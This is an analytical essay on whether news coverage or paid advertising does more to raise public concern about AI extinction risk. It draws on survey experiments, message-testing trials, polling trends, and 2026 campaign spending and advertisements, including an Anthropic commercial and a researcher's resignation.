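An experiment could measure whether news stories make people more worried about AI than advertisements do, which a donor can't learn by counting the minutes people spent on Coxon's thread or a sponsored video. Researchers would randomly show people a news story, an advertisement with the same message or something unrelated, then ask everyone how worried they are, straight away and again a month later. They would need the third group because survey answers can change just because people have been asked the same question twice.

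Such an experiment would be cheap. If answers on a scale of 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3, and the effects of the story and the advertisement differ by half a point, detecting the difference reliably would take about 560 people in each group, or 1,700 in total. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message tests. At that price, recruiting 1,700 people would cost about $14,000, or less than 0.2% of FLI's maximum advertising budget.

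The best-known experiments tested news and advertising separately, on different subjects and by different methods, so they allow only a loose comparison.

### News stories about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which also places articles about AI in the press, ran seven surveys of 50 Americans each in April 2023. Participants answered the same questions about human extinction before and after reading or watching one recent news item about AI. The table shows how many ranked AI higher among the likely causes of extinction afterwards, or named it for the first time. It also shows the average change in their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction (in percentage points) and in their concern (on a scale of 0 to 10).

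| News item | Ranked AI higher | Change in estimated chance | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| *Time* essay by Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| *Time* essay by Barten and Yampolskiy | No figure | About +4 | +1.3 |
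| Fox News article on Hinton | About 30% | About +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | About +8 | +0.7 |

Concern rose in every survey, by 1.2 points on average. That is a large change for a few minutes of reading, and probably an overestimate. Without a control group, the Observatory couldn't separate the effect of the articles from that of people guessing what the survey was for. The first column also leaves out anyone who ranked AI lower afterwards. With 50 people in each survey, most differences between the items mean little. For example, the gap between *The Economist* and CNN is two people.

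An earlier round with 500 American and Dutch participants gave similar results. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had somewhat more effect than articles. The Observatory didn't follow up with participants, but it cites earlier research in which such effects shrank by about half. If the same happened here, the 6.8-point rise would fall to about 3.4 points.

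Participants' answers before they read anything may be more revealing. When asked to name three events that could cause human extinction, 6.9% named AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%. The samples were small, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter could all have contributed. Still, awareness seems to have grown before the advertising campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

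*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. Answering a survey about AI can't explain the increase by itself, because the experiments compared people who saw different headlines. Even a headline can therefore raise concern, at least for as long as the survey lasts.

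Randomised studies on other subjects also suggest that news affects the public. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White arranged for mostly small American outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects at randomly chosen times, and social media users then posted more about those subjects. This is good evidence that coverage draws attention to a subject, but people can post about a subject without worrying about it.

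A British experiment also measured salience. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes how researchers drew 100 articles at random from two years of mainstream coverage of environmental protests, favouring the most-read ones. They compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. The environment was more salient to the readers, even though many people dislike the protests covered. AI risk is less familiar than climate change, so a story about it might have a larger effect, but more readers might also find it far-fetched.

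### What self-selection did to the Harvard survey

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering objections from Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad if companies carried on "largely unimpeded" rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

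The audience chose to spend an evening hearing why superintelligence would kill everyone, so it was far more worried than other groups from the start. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the clause about companies, gave an average of 16.2%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll with the same wording. We therefore can't infer the level of concern outside the room from the level inside it.

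The change in the audience's answers is a better measure, because it compares people with themselves. But people who go to a talk like this are probably more open to its argument than people who stay at home. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. If the 91 people outside the matched group didn't change their minds at all, the average change for the whole room was about 3 points, not 6.

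Self-selection could also hide part of the effect. Fifteen of the 89 had heard only a little about the argument before, and their estimates rose by 12 points on average, compared with 3 for those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried. An audience of newcomers might therefore have moved further, though it is hard to get newcomers to come and listen. The overall rise of about 6 points was no larger than the Observatory got from a single article or video, even though the Harvard audience had listened to one of the book's authors for an hour. This may be partly because so many of them already knew the argument.

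### Political advertisements change little

Research on advertising has better methods and less encouraging results. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published dozens of randomised experiments on advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race. The advertisements hardly changed what people thought of the candidates or how they planned to vote, and the effects varied little by sponsor, message or audience. *On or off topic?*, a study of targeted political advertising, cites a similar conclusion by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who argue that voters hear so many campaign messages before an election that a single one has little effect. According to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studies of digital campaigns also often find no effect on average, though some groups of voters respond.

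An advertisement about AI risk may have more room to change minds than one about Donald Trump had in 2016, when almost every American voter already had an opinion of him. ControlAI says that most of the lawmakers it met had never heard anyone explain extinction risk. At Harvard, people new to the argument also changed their estimates more than people who knew it well. If people are most influenced the first time they hear the argument, advertisers gain most by reaching them before the news does, and this advantage must have shrunk after September 2026.

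Negative advertisements can also backfire. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* found that American states with more spending on negative advertisements about the health-care law also had higher enrolment under it. In an experiment with 300 people, attack advertisements made viewers curious, and those who looked the subject up tended to become more supportive. A frightening advertisement could lead some people to try the chatbots it warns about. The same effect could help campaigners if super PACs' attacks on "doomers" lead voters to look up what the doomers are saying.

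The Observatory found that news raised concern by more than a point, while Coppock and colleagues found almost no change from advertising. Most of that gap could be because the Observatory had no control group and chose a subject that few people had thought about. The time people spend on a message probably matters more than who paid for it. In the Observatory's surveys, longer articles tended to raise awareness more. A ten-minute sponsored video may therefore work more like a news feature than like a 30-second ad.

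### Do people believe the messenger?

Marketers say that earned media is more persuasive than paid media because audiences trust it more. Research by the Existential Risk Observatory gives this some support. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised concern least. In the earlier round, participants also considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, which weakens the case for sponsored videos.

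But the outlets published different stories with different speakers. In the comments on the earlier study, one reader credited a CNN item's success to Stephen Hawking's reputation, while another thought the smooth delivery of a different speaker, James Barrat, explained it better. Another commenter warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Trump. Such people would probably distrust Fox. A conservative who regularly watches Fox might believe a warning there and ignore the same one on CNN, so the result is a poor guide to choosing outlets.

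A randomised experiment, however, found that the messenger had minimal impact. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his co-authors showed people messages about AI's energy use delivered by either a scientist or a journalist. The content mattered more, with negative messages raising support for regulation and lowering support for subsidies. But neither a scientist nor a journalist is obviously selling anything, so the experiment doesn't test the distrust that an advertiser faces. A better test would show people the same text with and without a label saying who paid for it.

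Coxon's warning had a different kind of credibility because he gave up his job and unvested stock to make it. An advertiser can hire a scientist to appear in a film, but viewers will know that the scientist lost nothing by it. This is probably the best argument for earned media about resignations, but it gives much less support to press coverage in general.

### Which warnings make people act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab tested messages about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It gave each participant one of 11 arguments, ranging from environmental damage and job losses to surveillance and human extinction, and measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage did best, with a score of 100 on the lab's index, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last with 14, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which includes the lab's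 own account. The index measures the relative strength of the arguments, not how many people each one moved. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear was. By the end, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The article's explanation is that a data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, so residents have a particular decision to oppose. Events outside the trial fit this explanation. Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it paused new data centres, while ControlAI counts 30,000 supporters who have contacted their lawmakers. But the article is an appeal for donations to campaigns against data centres, and it promotes the work of the Climate Emergency Fund, which has also funded Social Change Lab.

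Worry and action had different causes in the trial. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and the network concluded from this that warfare was the issue most likely to lead to protest. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the lab's own ranking puts the environment first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by campaign and agency staff, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. The two tests had different results for jobs, but extinction was a weak message in both.

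Other experiments give reasons not to rely on what people say motivates them. Shreedhar (2026), in *Tell, don't ask*, describes a trial of climate messages that she designed with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But urgent messages that told people what to do worked better on social media, in a test with 350,000 people, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could change both attitudes and behaviour, but no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. The Observatory's surveys measured only attitudes, so they are of little use to a campaign that wants people to write to lawmakers.

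Social Change Lab's trial is also weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026 than its ranking suggests. It tested written arguments six months before Coxon resigned, and a paragraph about superintelligence is a much weaker stimulus than a researcher on CNN explaining why he quit. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days of his resignation, so a warning about extinction can prompt at least a small action. The lab's proposal listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment might fail outside it.

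Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, objects to this kind of testing altogether. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI", and about the politicians, lobbyists and companies who then spread them. He thinks the public already believes data centres are far worse for the environment than they are. He compares this to the fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies encouraged that fear and that it led to millions of deaths from air pollution.

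Ng's objection is strong against a group that fears extinction but advertises about water use because that message tests better. The group would be misleading people about its reasons, and it might win rules that do nothing about superintelligence. ControlAI rejects this approach for much the same reason. The objection is weaker against message testing itself, which a campaign can use to find the clearest honest way to explain a danger. The companies that sell AI also test their advertisements. Ng's claim that his side had "beat back" the extinction argument has held up poorly, since the argument was on national television within six months.

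### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics have said since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial that year asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article adds a complaint from the global South that fears of extinction in rich countries hide suffering that is already happening.

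*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk would have to cause some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that effect would have to draw effort away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT could have caused both the fear and the investment, without the fear causing the investment. Investment need not displace work on present harms, and companies have their own reasons to care about harms that damage their brands.

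Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of the objection that concerns the public. Headlines about catastrophe did not make participants less worried about present harms, and with 10,800 people, the experiments should have detected any large drop. This result agrees with the weaker evidence from the 2023 search data. Participants in all three experiments were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

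A survey can't show whether attention to existential risk diverts limited money, staff or parliamentary time from AI's documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and leaves the question open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A minister who spends a week on a summit about extinction can't spend that week on biased algorithms. Newspaper space is also limited, but in the study of AI harms described earlier, existential risk appeared in too few stories to have crowded out other coverage.

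The distraction objection is weak as a claim about public opinion, but whether it holds for governments and donors remains unsettled. Critics could test this by comparing grants for work on present harms, or parliamentary questions about those harms, before and after the publicity of 2023.

### Has concern risen since 2023?

Pollsters rarely repeat the same question about AI, so trends are harder to find than single figures. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, while 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Wilson thinks people had not grasped the implications of their own beliefs, and that more outreach would therefore work. A simpler explanation is that people worry less about a risk that may be decades away. Only 9% thought extinction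 that likely within ten years, about the same as the share who worried a lot (just under 10%).

British polls show growing unease about AI in general. Worry, anxiety and fear all became more common between Public First's 2023 and 2024 surveys, although curiosity remained the most common feeling, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). *UK Compass* reports that by 2026, 69% of 2,774 adults surveyed were concerned about AI's future and 19% were excited. In a Deltapoll survey that June, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. *The Imminent Burst*, in the college's student newspaper Roar News, reports that the share of people who see more risks than benefits has grown since 2023. None of these questions asked about extinction,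 so the answers can't show whether warnings about it had any effect.

The American polls described earlier are closer to the subject. The table sets them side by side and separates concern from salience.

| When | Measure | Finding among Americans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern | 46% concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) |
| 2023 | Salience | Under 1% named AI as the most important political issue (AI Impacts) |
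| 2026, before Coxon resigned | Salience | 6% put AI among their top two issues (The Argument) |
| September 2026 | Concern | 73% concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac) |
| October 2026 | Concern | 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos) |

The increase from 46% to 73% is probably misleading, because YouGov and Quinnipiac used different wording. In YouGov's own series, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives between 2023 and September 2026. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the public, and concern among moderates rose by 9 points, the overall increase would be about 9 points, a third of the apparent 27.

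Support for strict rules was already high at the start, when 69% of Americans favoured a six-month pause in a YouGov poll. Three years later, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, published its own poll, in which 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited under stated conditions. Neither question covered what people would give up for such a rule, and a campaign's own poll may be biased, but support on this measure seems to have had little room to rise.

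The polls can't show whether news or advertising caused the rise in concern. FLI's television campaign, whose best-known advertisements did not mention extinction, began only in 2026, so advertising can explain little of the rise before then. Millions of people also started using AI themselves, which may also have affected how concerned they were. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, notes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, though they can also worry more about particular risks.

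Salience has moved further, but it started very low, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had reached only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's data. Voters who are already concerned need a reason to rank the danger above the price of food, rather than another argument that it is real. The Boiled Frogs experiment suggests that a news story can supply such a reason for at least a few minutes.

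## Can advertising create, amplify or prolong press coverage?

Advertising can lead to press coverage, including coverage of the advertisement itself. It can also repeat a warning for people who missed it the first time, or keep a subject in public view after reporters have moved on.

### An advertisement that became a story

Anthropic's commercial of July 2026 is the clearest case of an advertisement making news. The company's announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), lists public worries about lost jobs, creative work, human agency and AI in the wrong hands, but doesn't mention extinction. In it, Anthropic asks people to send in harder questions and promises to report what it does about them.

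The film is much darker. It opens with a burning house, and after a voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", it cuts to hundreds of gravestones. The questions turn hopeful about halfway through, and one speaker wonders whether AI could make her a better teacher and mother. Landymore reports that Anthropic showed the film during a World Cup quarter-final that weekend.

Anthropic's new ad was trade news at first. *Mother's new Anthropic ad* (Hall, 2026) presented it on 10 July as the latest work of an agency that had just won a top prize at Cannes for Anthropic. On 14 July Sam Altman wrote on X that he had taken the ad for satire, and the general press then had a quarrel between rivals to report. NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026), TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* all put his joke in the headline.

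The press mostly covered the advertisement and the company, and only occasionally the risk. Landymore was an exception. He took the gravestones as a reference to the fear that AI could kill everyone and made that his headline. The three articles about Altman's joke hardly touch on how AI could cause a catastrophe. According to NDTV, marketing professionals likewise thought viewers would remember the apocalyptic pictures and forget the call for accountability. Some viewers liked the advertisement, and TechRadar found YouTube comments calling it "profoundly beautiful".

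The film had 3.3 million views on X within days, about 2% of what Coxon's thread later got. Buying that many views at the $9 CPM used earlier would have cost about $30,000. Anthropic probably paid far more than that for the film and the World Cup slot, though neither price is public.

Anthropic had got into the news in a similar way in February, with Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for testing ads in ChatGPT. In Fortune (2026), the marketing commentator Scott Galloway argued that the advertisements worked because they recognised how many people use chatbots as therapists. The dispute between two companies made a good news story, but it had nothing to do with extinction. A campaign group such as ControlAI would struggle to copy either success, because the head of OpenAI has little reason to joke about it.

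Marketing research offers some support for the route through social media. *The Effects of Traditional and Social Earned Media on Sales* (Stephen and Galak, 2012) analysed 14 months of daily data from a website that arranges small loans. A press mention brought in more lending than a single blog or forum post, but posts were far more common and seemed to lead to press mentions. Altman's joke and the articles that followed fit this pattern. The study didn't cover advertisements, so it doesn't show how often an advertisement starts the conversation. Most probably don't, and those are rarely written about.

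### Replaying other people's words

An advertiser can also reuse something that has already been in the news. In June 2025 a new group called the Alliance for Secure AI spent a six-figure sum on two spots aimed at the Washington area. One replayed Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk, on Cruz's own podcast, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) reprints a news report on the purchase. The podcast and the news report were earned media, and the replay was paid media.

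The clip is valuable because Cruz had no obvious reason to help a group that wanted regulation, so a Republican viewer might trust the question more from him than from an actor. The group chose which few seconds to show and to whom, and could repeat them as often as its budget allowed. A short clip can also mislead, because a senator who asks about killer robots may not support the group's remedy.

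The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition launched in March 2026, has used the same technique. Its launch video replayed testimony to Congress by parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots, and it planned to spend at least eight figures that year, partly on advertising to highlight "harmful decisions of tech executives" (Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026)). Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) covered the launch. The testimony was about children's safety, so the video amplified concern about AI but not about AI risk in the sense used here.

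In September 2026 the group reportedly moved closer to that subject with a Michigan advertisement that replayed Dario Amodei's words about AI moving too fast. Neither the group nor a major news outlet seems to have confirmed this, so the report is weak evidence. Michigan would have been a natural place for the advertisement because its Senate candidates disagreed about AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican, had mocked AI "fearmongering" in March (Heartland Signal's *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears*, 2026). His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban recursive self-improvement and pause advanced AI development until a new agency could regulate it (Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*). But voters there would also have heard about the danger from the news and the candidates, so the advertisement's own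 effect would be almost impossible to isolate.

### Did anyone buy more time after September?

Political groups spent heavily on advertising in the eight weeks between Coxon's resignation and the midterm elections of 3 November. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, began a campaign on 7 October against candidates of both parties backed by the AI industry (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Later that month Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulating AI, bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

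The largest sums spent on AI-related political advertising did little to keep AI in view. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation of more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, has raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It funded a Utah advertisement praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas one praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action, which wants safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, also funded advertisements on both sides of the argument over Trump.

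These choices make sense for people trying to win elections. If AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, as Shor found, a candidate gains more from advertising about issues that voters rank higher. But as a result, tens of millions of dollars donated because of AI bought hardly any extra attention to it. Even if all of Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million of advertising was about AI, it was only about 0.02% of the $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising in the whole election.

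MIRI's Do Not Accept film comes closest to buying more attention for extinction risk. Lovett and Staelin (2016), in a study of how media build entertainment brands, distinguish reminding people about a programme from informing them about it. After a big news story, a campaign probably most needs to remind people, who have heard the claim and are starting to forget it. rcc's criticism that the film doesn't explain the danger would matter less if MIRI mainly wanted to remind people.

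Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this spending slowed the decline in attention, and the news made that hard to do. OpenAI paused training, six companies signed a White House accord and a Senate committee held its hearing, all within about three weeks of Coxon's thread. With so much free coverage, an advertisement bought in October could have added only a little, though one bought in a quiet month might do more. MIRI could get a rough answer by comparing how searches changed in New York, where it planned outdoor advertising, and in similar cities after the posters went up.

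### Who controls the message

| | Paid media | Earned media |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The campaign writes it | The speaker chooses the statement, and editors choose the quotation and headline |
| Timing | The campaign picks the date | It depends on other news, though an embargo helps |
| Audience | The campaign picks places and groups | Each outlet has its own readers, and sharing can go far beyond them |
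| Repetition | As often as the budget allows | Usually a few days, unless something new happens |

An advertiser has more control in every row of the table, but only until people react. Anthropic approved every second of its film, yet the headlines were about satire. Coxon bought no advertising, and his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone still reached the public almost word for word. He had written one alarming sentence that an editor could quote whole, whereas viewers had to interpret Anthropic's picture of gravestones.

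Targeting different audiences can also backfire. Leading the Future's network showed different groups opposite messages, but Google publishes an archive of political advertisements, so Koltai could set the pro-MAGA and anti-MAGA videos side by side. The advertisements avoided the subject of AI, yet they led to a story about AI money the day before the election.

Repetition is the one advantage of advertising that earned media can hardly match, because few news stories last long enough for people to see the message the seven to ten times that marketers recommend. Coxon's story did, for people who follow the news closely. Someone who saw one television interview would need later events or advertising to see the message six more times.

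### The charge that donors manufacture the alarm

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He has since launched his own AI super PAC. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that is weak evidence that the book caused the attack.

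Coxon's critics see his resignation as part of a plot to win global rules that favour the biggest companies, Hindustan Times reports. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, which gives the suspicion a financial basis. A donor who funds warnings about AI could profit from them if the donor also owns part of a company known for taking them seriously.

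Advocates have a good reply to the charge about profit. ControlAI and MIRI want a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from building what it is trying to build, and Coxon named Anthropic in his first post. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many in the movement are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. He worries that the money makes the warnings too mild, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's worry.

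The charge that the movement coordinates is partly true. Coxon's friends helped his thread, for example, though he says he decided to leave on his own. Coordination can explain how a statement spread so quickly, but it doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

Sacks's larger claim, that the movement turned consumers against AI, fits the evidence badly. Extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in the Seismic Foundation's research, so the movement's most important argument can't be the main reason people dislike AI. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements were closer to what people worry about, but AI companies spent far more on their own advertisements.

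The industry's side also buys the appearance of popular support. Build American AI, a policy group partly funded by Leading the Future, describes its list of more than 500,000 supporters as "grassroots". Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to gather sign-ups. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views by early March, at $42 to $60 per thousand views. If nearly all the names came from the advertisements, each cost roughly a dollar. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". Transformer points out that Public First Action attacks "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

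Some campaigners accept the contest. Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but that while they do, he prefers some of the money to be on the side of regulation. This is a reasonable position on elections, but a less comfortable one for someone whose warning depends on being disinterested.

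### Does visible money devalue unpaid warnings?

Anthropic is the best case for thinking that advertising can create, amplify or prolong press coverage. In Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, Jeff Beer argues that a company that presents itself as the responsible one has to meet that standard in every later advertisement. He quotes an Instagram user who thought the gloom in the first half of Anthropic's film was the company's business model. IBTimes UK reports a kinder reading from marketing analysts, who compare the film to tobacco companies admitting harm to win trust, and notes that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public.

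That suspicion has spread to Amodei's unpaid statements. On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused him of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Amodei's warnings may be sincere, and he has made them for years, but listeners now have an easy reason to discount them. Moreno might have objected even if Anthropic had never bought an advertisement, since the share sale alone gave him a reason.

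Coxon was better protected because he left without Anthropic stock, and the accusation of a plot didn't stop his post from reaching a huge audience or Cruz from taking it seriously. We don't know how many people heard the accusation and dismissed the warning. Researchers could investigate by showing two groups the same text by Coxon, adding for one group a sentence about the donor-funded organisations that helped to spread it. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale of concern would take about 4,500 people, who would cost roughly $37,000 to recruit at Social Change Lab's price.

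Until someone runs that test, a cautious group would spend no advertising money on people who resign. It would advise them, publicly disclose that, and leave them out of its advertisements, because a researcher who appears in a sponsored film a month after quitting looks much more like a hired spokesman. The group would lose some of its best material this way. Replaying a clip from a news interview, as the Alliance for Secure AI did with Cruz and Musk, is a compromise, since the speaker receives nothing, though critics may not notice the difference.
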